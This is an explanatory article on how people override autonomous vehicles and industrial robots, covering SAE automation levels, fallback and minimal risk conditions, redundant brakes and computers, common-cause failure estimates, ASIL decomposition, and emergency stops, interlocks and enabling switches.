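# Human override and procedural safeguards in autonomous ground vehicles and robots

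## Who can override an autonomous machine, and what an override does

Autonomous ground vehicles and robots move themselves, or move a tool or a load, without a person directing each motion. They include robotaxis, driverless lorries, mine trucks, warehouse carts, factory arms and legged robots. Very few work entirely without people. Someone can press a button, take the wheel, withhold permission for a manoeuvre or send a new route over a data link. Automatic devices cover cases where nobody acts in time, and working rules specify who checks the machine, who may enter its area and who may restart it.

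An override is any act by which a person stops, corrects or replaces what the autonomous system is doing. There are four kinds, which differ greatly in what the person must do and in the state the machine is left in.

### Stop, veto, correct, take over

A stop ends the machine's motion. The person stopping it needs to know little more than that something is wrong and that further movement could make it worse. Factory workers have a red button for this. For road vehicles, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, provides the standard vocabulary and describes an emergency lever that passengers could use to demand a stop in a vehicle without driver controls.

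A veto blocks one action and leaves the machine in control of everything else. Some driverless vehicles propose a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked van, and wait for a remote employee to authorise it. If the employee does not, the vehicle stays where it is.

Correcting a machine means changing the information or goal it acts on while it keeps doing the work. In one example from SAE International, a vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In another, the worker draws a new path around unannounced roadworks.

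Taking over, which means that the person does the driving, is the most demanding of the four kinds of override. Someone who takes over a car at 120 km/h needs to have hands and feet on the controls and know the car's speed, its lane and the traffic around it, while the car covers 33 metres every second. Stopping the machine can be right even when the person has misunderstood the cause of the trouble, but it leaves the machine wherever it stops. A correction can cause a collision if, for example, a person advises the vehicle to drive over a bag that turns out to hold a concrete block.

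Existing terminology does not always distinguish these powers. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reviews the competing vocabularies and reports a category called "remote intervention", which includes releasing a vehicle to start or continue its trip, starting a safe stop and switching the automation off. A company that says its staff can "intervene remotely" may therefore mean any of these actions, which carry different risks.

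### Who holds which power

A driver with a working steering wheel and pedals can do all four, as can a safety operator, the trained employee who supervises an autonomous vehicle during testing or early service. A remote worker's powers depend on what the company has built. In remote assistance, the worker supplies information or permission while the vehicle still drives itself, whereas in remote driving the worker steers and brakes over a data link. A robotaxi passenger can usually do little more than request a stop.

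Bystanders have more direct control over a factory robot than over a driverless car. Anyone who can reach the emergency stop beside a factory arm can press it, but a pedestrian facing a driverless car normally has no such button and can only change what the car's sensors detect, for instance by standing in its way.

Police officers and firefighters have legal authority over traffic, but that authority does not by itself give them a technical means of control. In an example from SAE International, an officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, and an automated car picks up the message. The officer is not a remote driver of the car, because the announcement only creates a condition to which the automation may or may not respond. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that the automation often does not respond. Human drivers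 recognise uniforms, hand signals and improvised barriers, but current automated vehicles cannot do so reliably, so responders have to go through the operator's remote staff or move the vehicle by hand. Both take time at a scene where a delay of seconds may matter.

Regulators act more slowly and on many machines at once. A regulator can veto the operation of a whole fleet by suspending its permit, but it cannot act in time to correct a car that is drifting out of its lane.

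### Who supplies the fallback: the SAE levels

When a road vehicle's automation can no longer drive, either a person takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a stop. This response is called the fallback, and the person's role depends on which kind the vehicle uses. SAE International's six levels of driving automation are useful for understanding overrides because they specify whether a person or the vehicle performs the fallback.

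| Level | Who watches the road | Who supplies the fallback | If the person asks for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | The driver already has it |
| 1 and 2: driver assistance | Driver | Driver | System releases it at once |
| 3: conditional automation | Automated driving system | Person in readiness | System releases it at once |
| 4: high automation | Automated driving system | Automated driving system | System may delay, or the vehicle may have no controls for a driver |
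| 5: full automation | Automated driving system | Automated driving system | As at Level 4 |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but it detects and responds to only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch for the rest and act without any prompt. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions.

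At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must remain able to respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume driving. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even though they were not monitoring it. The person must also respond to faults that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre, whether or not the system signals. Some Level 3 cars can stop themselves when, say, a clear hard shoulder is available, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do so in every case.

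A Level 4 system has to manage its own fallback, and the person in the car is a passenger who may be asleep. The definitions therefore allow the system to delay a passenger's request for control in a tight bend, or until the car has left a convoy whose gaps are too short for a human driver. A manufacturer may even rule out human fallback altogether to reduce the risk of a crash. The definitions also place a driverless vehicle at Level 3 if it depends on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally.

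Unlike Level 4, Level 5 has no restrictions on its operational design domain. This domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day, for which the manufacturer designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Level 3 and 4 systems monitor these limits and will not engage outside them. In practice, the limits can be unclear. A motorway system that needs visible lane lines may follow its map and the car ahead through a short faded stretch, but issue a takeover request when the lines vanish for longer.

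The levels describe what a person is supposed to do under a system's design, so any claim that people actually do it needs separate evidence. Manufacturers assign the levels according to design intent, and SAE International states that no complete set of tests could establish a system's level from outside. A person who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as its fallback. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a safety operator sits in it and intervenes.

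### When stopping is safe

A safe state is a condition in which a machine poses no unreasonable risk to the people around it. For a factory arm, that usually means standing still. Once the motors lose power and the brakes clamp the joints, most of the danger is over. Stopping can still leave someone pinned against a fixture, and a gripper may drop its load when it loses power, but designers can start by assuming that stopping helps.

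By contrast, a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for drivers approaching at 30 metres per second or more, and its passengers may step out into traffic. A person or system must also watch the road and steer while the car brakes. From 120 km/h, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about 11 seconds and 185 metres to stop the car.

Engineers therefore distinguish fail-safe systems from fail-operational ones. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state after a fault, as the arm does when its power is cut. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault for long enough to reach a safe state. A driverless car on a motorway needs fail-operational braking, steering, sensing and computing, which is the main reason its safeguards cost so much more than a factory arm's.

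For road vehicles, the end point is called a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk can remain, because the vehicle may reach a hard shoulder or may stop in its lane if the fault or the road leaves no better option. UN Regulation No. 185 uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which arguably makes the remaining risk clearer. A UN forum approved this first set of global rules for automated driving in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation takes effect in early 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object, according to the notice from the United Nations (2026).

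An autonomous vehicle can still be unsafe after it stops. Among the cases that Tandon and colleagues collected, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi reportedly blocked an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting, until first responders steered it aside by hand. The Austin case involved no collision, so a safety record that counted only crashes would miss it. The cases come from news reports, hearings and court papers, which show that such stops happen but give no rate per mile or per stop.

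### Why people come last in the order of safeguards

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, requires designers to remove hazards by design first, then guard against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings, instructions and training. For a factory arm, a designer would first ask whether a slower, weaker arm could do the job or whether a different layout could keep people away from it. The designer would then add a fence with an interlock, a device that prevents the arm from running while the gate is open. Signs and training would address the remaining risks.

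The scheme favors measures that depend less on people. Once a hazard is removed, nobody has to watch for it, and a fence works as well on a night shift as it does during an inspection. A warning works only if someone notices it, understands it and acts correctly every time. The emergency stop is hard to place in this scheme because it is hardware that does nothing until a person presses it. The standard treats it as a complement to guards, never as a replacement for them.

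The same order applies to vehicles. Restricting the operational design domain removes hazards, since a truck that never runs in fog cannot crash in fog. Duplicate brakes and automatic stopping serve as guards. Takeover requests, supervision and remote help rely on people. Human attention ranks as the weakest kind of safeguard in this order, yet a Level 2 car relies mainly on it to catch whatever the system misses. A Level 4 car relies on engineering instead, which changes what the manufacturer has to prove in its safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This alone does not make the car safer, since the engineering may be poor, and SAE International explicitly declines to rank one level above another.

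### One fault, followed through the safeguards

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway when its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, stops working.

Some safeguards act before the automation engages. A technician may have inspected the sensor that morning, and a self-test may have kept the automation off until the lidar gave valid readings. These checks make a failure on the road less likely but don't help once one happens.

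The car's own monitoring now has to detect the loss of the lidar, because a passenger cannot feel a lidar fail the way they can feel a tyre burst. Detection is easy if the sensor stops sending data. If it keeps sending plausible but wrong distances, the software has to detect that they conflict with the camera and radar data, and none of the automatic responses to the fault will begin until it does.

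If the redundant radar and cameras can still cover the road ahead, the system keeps driving, probably at a lower speed. How long it may continue depends on what the manufacturer has shown these sensors can do.

If they are not enough, the level decides what follows:

- At Level 2, the feature may display a fault message and disengage at once. The driver was supposed to be watching all along and has to steer immediately.
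- At Level 3, the car issues a takeover request. In SAE International's closest example, a failed radar, the system slows down and continues to drive for several seconds so that the person can resume control in an orderly way.
- At Level 4, the car carries out the fallback itself. It switches on the hazard lights, moves to the shoulder if it can, stops and calls for assistance.

If the person in the Level 3 car does not respond, the vehicle may have a last resort that SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy. The vehicle makes a controlled stop in its current lane with the hazard lights on, without trying to find a better place. The same function can stop a Level 4 car that has lost both its main and backup power, or all its computing. It is part of the vehicle rather than the ADS because it has to work when the ADS no longer does.

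Remote staff may receive an alert during these seconds, but they mainly help after the car has stopped. They can look through its cameras, speak to the passengers and decide whether it should move again. They cannot restore the missing distance measurements. If the car can be driven remotely, someone may move it slowly to a safer place; otherwise a recovery crew has to fetch it.

If the car has stopped in a live lane, police officers may reach it before the company does. They need to know how to keep it from moving while they work beside it, and whom to call. Afterwards, the company's procedures determine who examines the lidar, who approves the repair and whether the rest of the fleet, which carries the same sensor, should go out the next morning.

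## Redundant brakes, steering, power and computers

In an ordinary car, the driver's muscles are a backup for the brakes and steering. If the brake booster fails, the pedal still pushes fluid to the brakes, though the driver must press much harder. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheels through the steering column. A vehicle that nobody is driving lacks this backup. Motors, pumps and valves carry out every command from its computers, so losing a single power supply could disable the steering and brakes together.

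The backup also has to last until the vehicle has stopped or, in a Level 3 car, until the person in the driver's seat has resumed control.

### What developers duplicate

Aurora builds driverless lorries in the United States, and its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* lists redundant steering, braking, power management, motion management, energy storage, communication and computing. The robotaxi company Waymo describes a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply, a complete second braking system, and independent power sources for each critical driving system. Two inertial units track the car's motion and check each other, and either can take over from the other. Separate collision-avoidance systems can slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond.

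Waymo has described its backup computing in two ways. Its website describes a secondary computer that runs constantly and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the primary has failed. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the computer to two engines that normally work as one unit, with either taking over if the other has a fault. Sharing the work uses the spare hardware on every trip, but a fault then removes capacity the car was using. Waymo does not state whether the remaining half can finish the trip or only stop the car. Both companies describe their backup systems but give no failure rates for them.

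Some parts don't need a backup. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a BMW design with two channels, each a complete chain from sensors to actuators. Both channels have their own brakes and power steering, but only the main channel has a drive unit. If the drive unit fails by producing no output, the car coasts, which the design treats as safe.

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue more generally that the hardware a vehicle needs after a fault depends on what it must still do. Continuing at reduced speed takes more surviving equipment than reaching the hard shoulder. They also check sensing in each direction, because a car can keep enough sensing overall and still be blind on the side where it has to merge. In their model of an invented Level 4 vehicle, deleting components alone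 could save little. Moving sensors and merging functions worked better, and the best candidate design cut lifetime cost by 5.55 percent. The inputs are synthetic, so that percentage can't be used to estimate savings on a real car.

### The first seconds after a fault

The vehicle first has to detect the fault. Aurora's fault management system continuously runs health checks, each tied to a condition for normal driving, and treats a failed check as a fault. A check might compare the commanded wheel angle with the measured one, or look for a regular signal that a healthy computer sends.

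Backup steering has little time to take over. Suppose a car is in a bend that requires a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared when its steering motor stops producing torque and the wheels straighten. After half a second the car is a quarter of a metre off its intended path, and after one second it is a full metre off. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so the backup has to be steering well before one second has passed.

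Next the vehicle isolates the faulty part. A steering motor that pushes the wrong way will work against its replacement until something disconnects it, and a short circuit in one power supply can lower the voltage of the other if the two stay connected. Engineers therefore prefer fail-silent parts, which stop sending commands when they detect an internal error.

A vehicle can switch to its backup quickly only if the backup is already running. In the BMW design, the fallback channel's control software stays in a "ready" state while the main channel is active. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) analyses a related vehicle control system with three fallback channels. The control logic selects one according to which control unit, data bus or power supply has failed. Because this logic must be right for many combinations of faults, both studies used exhaustive mathematical analysis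 of a model to check it.

After the switch, the vehicle determines how far to keep driving. Aurora's system assesses the severity of the fault and the state of the whole vehicle, then selects a response that engineers defined in advance. Its trucks slow down when sensing degrades and pull over when they cannot drive safely.

A vehicle running on its backup has no further backup, which limits how long it should keep driving. If the surviving channel fails once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance of losing it is about 1 in 6 million over another minute of driving and 1 in 100,000 over another hour.

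Aurora has tested part of this sequence on public roads. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that engineers introduced artificial faults that the system interpreted as sensor damage, and the truck switched on its hazard lights. Such a test shows how the truck responds to a fault its software can already detect, but it provides less evidence about faults the engineers did not anticipate.

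### Duplicate channels, voting and dissimilar designs

Two identical channels are the simplest form of redundancy. If one reports its own failure, the other carries on. If they disagree and neither reports a fault, comparing them reveals an error but not which channel is wrong. For example, one may command full braking while the other does not. Letting either channel brake alone makes a missed stop less likely but a needless one more likely, while requiring both to agree has the opposite effect.

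A third channel can settle the disagreement through two-out-of-three voting, in which the system follows any two channels that agree. If three sensors report speeds of 30.1, 30.2 and 45 metres per second, the voter discards the last reading and the vehicle continues without having to diagnose the faulty sensor. More generally, *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines an M-out-of-N system as one that works as long as at least M of its N channels work.

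Voting has drawbacks beyond the extra hardware. If each channel has a probability p of failing during a trip, two-out-of-three voting loses its majority with a probability of about 3p², compared with p² for the failure of a pair in which one healthy channel suffices. The pair's advantage depends on the assumption that a failed channel always detects its own failure. The voter can also fail. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that voting and handover logic introduce their own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect.

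Dissimilar channels are meant to avoid the design errors that identical channels share. One channel might use a different processor, different sensors and software from a separate team. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) reviews several automated driving designs that run two dissimilar channels on separate platforms and arbitrate between them. This approach requires a second development programme. The channels' outputs will also differ slightly even when both are working. For instance, they may choose different but equally safe paths around a parked van. The comparison has to tolerate such differences but still detect dangerous ones.

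### A simple monitor that can overrule the planner

A planner that drives well in city traffic is a large program, much of it machine-learned, and nobody can prove that it will behave correctly in every case. A simpler program can check each plan before the vehicle follows it.

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) credits this pattern, called the Simplex architecture, to the computer scientist Lui Sha. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) explains that a high-performance controller runs the system while a monitor compares the system's behaviour with a safe envelope. When the system nears the edge of that envelope, the monitor switches to a simpler controller that engineers can verify much more thoroughly.

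In automated driving, a common version has a doer, a checker and a fallback. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a selector that can approve the doer's proposal, reject it or switch to a fallback channel that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

For example, the planner might propose continuing at 20 metres per second. The checker allows 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond, during which the car travels 6 metres. It then assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, which takes another 33 metres, so the car needs 39 metres of clear road. If the lidar detects something solid in the path at 35 metres, the checker rejects the proposal without having to identify the object.

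*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept* criticizes the doer-checker architecture for depending on an ideal monitor, and proposes layered monitoring that tolerates a faulty one. A real monitor may approve a dangerous proposal, or reject a good one and stop the car unnecessarily. A monitor that checks ten proposals a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million would cause a needless intervention about every 28 hours.

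The fallback must also be able to rescue the vehicle from the situation it is in when the fallback takes control. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 unsuccessful runs from randomised fault scenarios. The fallback activated in all 30 but was insufficient, and 21 of the runs involved dense traffic. The monitor had generally detected the problem, but sometimes too late for the vehicle to have any good options left. In such cases, better detection would help mainly if it came earlier.

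### One cause, two failures

Duplication makes total failure less likely because the failure probabilities of independent channels multiply. If two channels each fail at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, or once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail during a one-hour trip is 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Real channels share things: a connector type, a coolant loop, a batch of chips, a technician. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent parts together. The most widely used way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, which dates from 1974 and the nuclear power industry, according to Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*. The model divides each channel's failure rate λ in two:

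- independent failures, at a rate of (1 − β)λ
- shared failures, which take out every channel at once, at a rate of βλ

With β at 5 percent, shared causes contribute 0.05 × 0.00001, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, to the chance of losing both channels in an hour. Independent failures contribute (0.95 × 0.00001)², or about 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, nearly all of it from shared causes, which is 5,000 times the figure for full independence.

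| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance of losing both channels in an hour | Improvement over a single channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 100,000-fold |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100-fold |
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20-fold |
| 12% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8-fold |
| 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5-fold |

When failures shared by both channels dominate, adding the second channel improves reliability by a factor of roughly 1/β, however good the individual channels are. If β is 5 percent, duplication makes the function about 20 times as reliable. That gain is worthwhile but far smaller than the 100,000-fold gain calculated by multiplying the channels' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

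β therefore matters more than almost any other number in the calculation. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives 1 to 10 percent as typical of well-designed redundant equipment and treats 5 percent as realistic. Values are higher when the components share their environment, design or maintenance. When engineers lack failure data, they usually estimate β with the method in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the method as scoring the answers to 37 questions, such as whether the cables of the two channels follow separate routes and whether technicians service the channels at different times.

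Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended values of 11 to 20 percent for β, the fraction of failures attributed to a common cause. The industry's data handbook had given 5 to 7 percent. For shutdown valves, common-cause events had affected 68 of 279 dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics had not detected, and the recommended β rose from 5 to 12 percent.

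Govardhan Rao, by contrast, finds that the IEC method's estimates are often conservative and can add needless complexity and cost. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Hauge and colleagues compared their counts with handbook values, while Govardhan Rao discusses a checklist as railways use it. The oil and gas figures come from counted failures, so they are the stronger evidence that β can exceed the usual assumption. However, they varied greatly between installations, and valves on an offshore platform are a poor guide to the brakes of a car.

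In Govardhan Rao's railway data, operational factors were the main source of common-cause failures, whereas the defences in the standard concentrate on design. This finding also applies to vehicles. A technician who miscalibrates one steering sensor may make the same mistake on its backup, even if the two have separate cables and power supplies. Events outside the vehicle can affect a whole fleet at once, as happened to robotaxis during an outage in Wuhan and a blackout in San Francisco.

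Adding a third channel may help a great deal or not at all. The basic beta-factor model assumes that a shared event disables every channel, so three channels fail together as often as two, at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Lagos and Ávila also use a model in which each shock disables each channel with a certain probability. Set to the same 5 percent for every pair, this model gives a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for losing all three, 20 times lower. Data on pairs of channels cannot show which model is right.

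All these figures assume that both channels were working at the start of the trip, but a dormant backup can fail without anyone noticing. If the backup fails at the same rate of 0.00001 per hour and is tested only every 1,000 hours, it will be out of action about 0.5 percent of the time on average. The main channel then fails with no working backup at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 500 times the figure for two independent channels that both work at the start. A self-test before each trip removes most of this risk, provided that it applies the backup brakes and doesn't just check the status their controller reports.

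### Splitting a safety requirement

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. It gives each safety goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters, and how well people could avoid the harm, which the standard rates in controllability classes. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

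Developing a whole planner to ASIL D may be impractical. The standard therefore allows engineers to split a requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become:

- ASIL B in both elements
- ASIL C in one and ASIL A in the other
- ASIL D in one and QM in the other

The last option suits the doer-checker pattern. For example, the requirement might be that the car must not drive into a solid object ahead. If the checker and its path to the brakes meet ASIL D on their own, the planner can remain at QM for that requirement.

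Each element must be able to satisfy the requirement alone, and the engineers must show that the two are sufficiently independent. To do this, they analyse dependent failures, looking for single causes that could make both elements fail and for faults in one that could spread to the other. A shared clock, power supply or software library can invalidate the split.

Splitting allows each element to be developed less rigorously, but the complete function must still meet the same hardware target. For ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. The pair of channels in the example, at 5 × 10⁻⁷, would exceed this by a factor of 50. To meet the target, engineers would have to reduce β from 5 percent to below 0.1 percent with the same channels, or keep β at 5 percent and use channels that each fail less than once in 5 million hours.

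Factory robots and mobile machines come under other standards. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and ISO 13849, for the safety-related controls of machinery, uses performance levels from a to e. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the two scales line up by their permitted rate of dangerous failures:

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
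| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | no level | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | no level |

The example pair would exceed the strictest level in the table if its failures were fully independent, but with 5 percent of failures shared, it falls in the band for SIL 2 and performance level d.

A system needs more than a failure rate in the right band to qualify for a level, because both standards also set requirements for its structure and for how engineers develop it. A draft ISO technical report on ISO 13849 includes diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect, among the inputs alongside the beta factor. The automotive levels have no official equivalents in the table. ASIL D and SIL 3 are often treated as neighbours, but a part certified to one does not automatically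 satisfy the other.

### When nothing is broken

Redundancy protects against faults, but a vehicle can also cause harm when every component works as designed, because the sensors cannot perceive a hazard or the software misinterprets it. ISO 21448 covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Aurora makes the same distinction, describing ISO 26262 as dealing with failures of a function and ISO 21448 as dealing with situations that exceed the function's performance limits.

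Suppose two computers run the same neural network on the same camera images, and the network mistakes the side of a pale overturned lorry for open sky. Both computers are working properly and agree with each other. For this error β is 100 percent, so the second computer adds no protection. Voting can make things worse, because two similar channels that misread the scene will outvote a dissimilar one that reads it correctly. The checklist method in IEC 61508 does not capture this problem because its annex covers hardware-related common causes (IEC, 2010).

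Using different kinds of sensor helps with part of the problem. Radar may detect the lorry because it does not depend on colour, but it can't replace the camera for reading traffic lights. Ferreira and Fallahi describe earlier research on this incomplete redundancy, in which each sensor preserves only some of the information the vehicle needs. The geometric checker described above would catch the lorry if the lidar returned a clear echo. It would not catch a flooded underpass if the water's surface registered as road in the sensor data, because both the planner and the checker would treat the path as clear.

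Aslam et al. (2026) argue in *Connected Dependability Cage* that fail-operational research has focused on conventional control systems and has mostly left out monitoring machine-learned perception in unfamiliar surroundings. They propose monitors that check for such situations while the vehicle drives and trigger reduced operation or a minimal risk manoeuvre. Recognising that a scene is unfamiliar is harder than noticing that a computer has stopped responding.

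ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Aurora classes icy roads as known and unsafe, and keeps its trucks off them. Its example of an unknown and unsafe scenario is a truck carrying a wind-turbine blade, when the developer had never considered that a load could be that long. Developers search for such scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests, and then change the system or restrict its operational design domain. Until they find a particular scenario, the vehicle's health checks will pass in it and report no fault for the fault management system to handle.

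## Emergency stops, interlocks and separation distances for robots

A robot arm can pass all its health checks while it is about to hit someone. Factories therefore stop robots through separate switches, sensors and circuits that need no information about the robot's task. These detect simple events, such as a door opening, someone crossing a light beam or a worker pressing a red button.

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to avert an emergency or reduce its harm. A safety device triggers a protective stop, for instance when someone enters a guarded area. According to *Industrial robots*, a 2015 guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), every industrial robot needs a separate input for each type of stop.

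### From the button to the motors

In a typical emergency-stop circuit, current flows through two closed contacts in the button to a safety controller. Pressing the button opens both contacts and interrupts the current, which causes the controller to stop the robot. A cut cable also interrupts the current, so it stops the robot instead of silently disabling the button.

The safety controller then switches off two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches in the motors' power supply. Springs open the contactors, the motors lose power, and other springs clamp the brakes on the arm's joints. Either contactor can cut the supply alone, so the stop still works if the contacts of one have welded together. The controller checks for welded contacts and prevents the robot from restarting until someone replaces the faulty part.

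A robot's safety stops bypass the program that plans its motion, because that program may be the cause of the danger. It may have frozen or be working from a wrong position for the arm, and a stop request sent to it would have to wait for a response. People also change the program for each new task, and any change could break a stop that relied on it. DGUV says that production programs normally don't meet the safety requirements and that a robot needs an independent two-channel system above them. The program may also receive the stop signal so that it can slow the arm smoothly, but the power goes off whether or not it responds.

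*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Siemens' calculation for a circuit of this kind. The result is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 136 million hours, which is low enough for the highest performance level. The two contactors account for a fifth of that rate. The figure covers hardware failures but not the chance that nobody presses the button in time.

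### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Contactors cut the supply to an arm and brakes clamp its joints |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then power goes off | An arm carrying a car door slows along its path, stops and then loses power |
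| 2 | The motors brake the machine and power stays on | An arm holds still while a worker loads a part, then continues |

A Category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, but stopping a moving arm with its mechanical brakes wears them out, and worn brakes make later stops less safe. Many modern motor drives can make a Category 0 stop without contactors by using safe torque off, a function that prevents the drive from producing torque. *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, from the drive maker SEW-EURODRIVE, equates this function with Category 0.

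A category 1 stop reduces wear on the brakes but relies on drive electronics that, DGUV notes, are normally unsuitable for safety functions. If the electronics fail during the stop, the arm may coast or accelerate. A safety-rated timer therefore cuts the power after a set interval, whatever the drive is doing. If the drive does not respond to the braking command and the arm keeps moving at 1 metre per second, a half-second timer lets it travel half a metre before the power goes off, and somewhat further while the brakes take hold. Newer controllers monitor the deceleration and can cut the power sooner.

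In a Category 2 stop the motors could still move the arm, so something has to check that it stays still. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a version in which any movement triggers an immediate stop. The robot may resume by itself once sensors confirm that nobody is in the area, which saves time when people come and go often. The article *Stop Categories* notes that the standard ISO 13850 allows only Categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

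### Why the red button does not replace the fence

ISO 13850, like ISO 12100, treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards, since people take time to react. If a worker needs 1.5 seconds to notice an arm moving towards a colleague and press the button, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.5 metres before it begins to stop. The colleague may be unable to reach a button.

Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires a protective stop and an independent emergency stop for every robot system or cell. Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the robot, which needs a separate start command.

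An emergency stop button may also fail to stop the machine a worker expects it to stop. A teach pendant, the portable unit with which workers program a robot, has its own emergency stop, which does not work when the pendant is unplugged. DGUV therefore tells companies to store unplugged pendants where nobody will reach for them in an emergency. Large installations may divide their emergency stops into sections, so that a button halts only some of the machines, and signs and training then have to make clear which ones.

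### A guard door, step by step

A door in the fence needs an interlock, which works as follows:

1. While the door is closed, a switch on the frame detects an actuator on the door and keeps two circuits closed. The safety controller permits automatic operation.
2. A worker opens the door. The actuator leaves the switch and both circuits open.
3. The controller triggers a protective stop. If only one circuit has opened, it also registers a fault and blocks a restart.
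4. While the worker clears a jam, the open door keeps the robot from running automatically.
5. The worker leaves, closes the door and presses a reset button outside the fence.
6. Someone gives a separate start command.

A robot arm has to stop before a worker who opens the fence door can reach it. If the door is half a metre from the arm, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second reaches the arm in about 0.3 seconds. An arm that needs 0.6 seconds to stop would still be moving. The designer can move the fence outwards or fit guard locking, a bolt that keeps the door shut until the arm has stopped.

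The interlock switch on a robot cell's door detects only whether the door is closed. If one worker closes the door and presses reset while another is behind a machine, the interlock will allow the robot to start. The reset button should therefore be where its user can see the whole cell, and maintenance crews also lock off the power.

### The three-position enabling switch

Some jobs, such as teaching the robot where to grip a part, require a worker inside the fence while the robot moves. In the usual manual mode, the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the worker holds an enabling switch, normally on the pendant.

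| Position | Effect |
|---|---|
| Released | Robot cannot move |
| Held in the middle | Robot may move |
| Squeezed past the middle | Robot cannot move |

The third position stops the robot if a frightened worker clenches their hand instead of letting go. With an older two-position switch, a clenched hand keeps the robot moving. After a hard squeeze, easing back to the middle position does not re-enable the robot, so the worker has to let go and start again. Industrial robots built since ISO 10218-1 took effect in February 2007 must have the three-position type.

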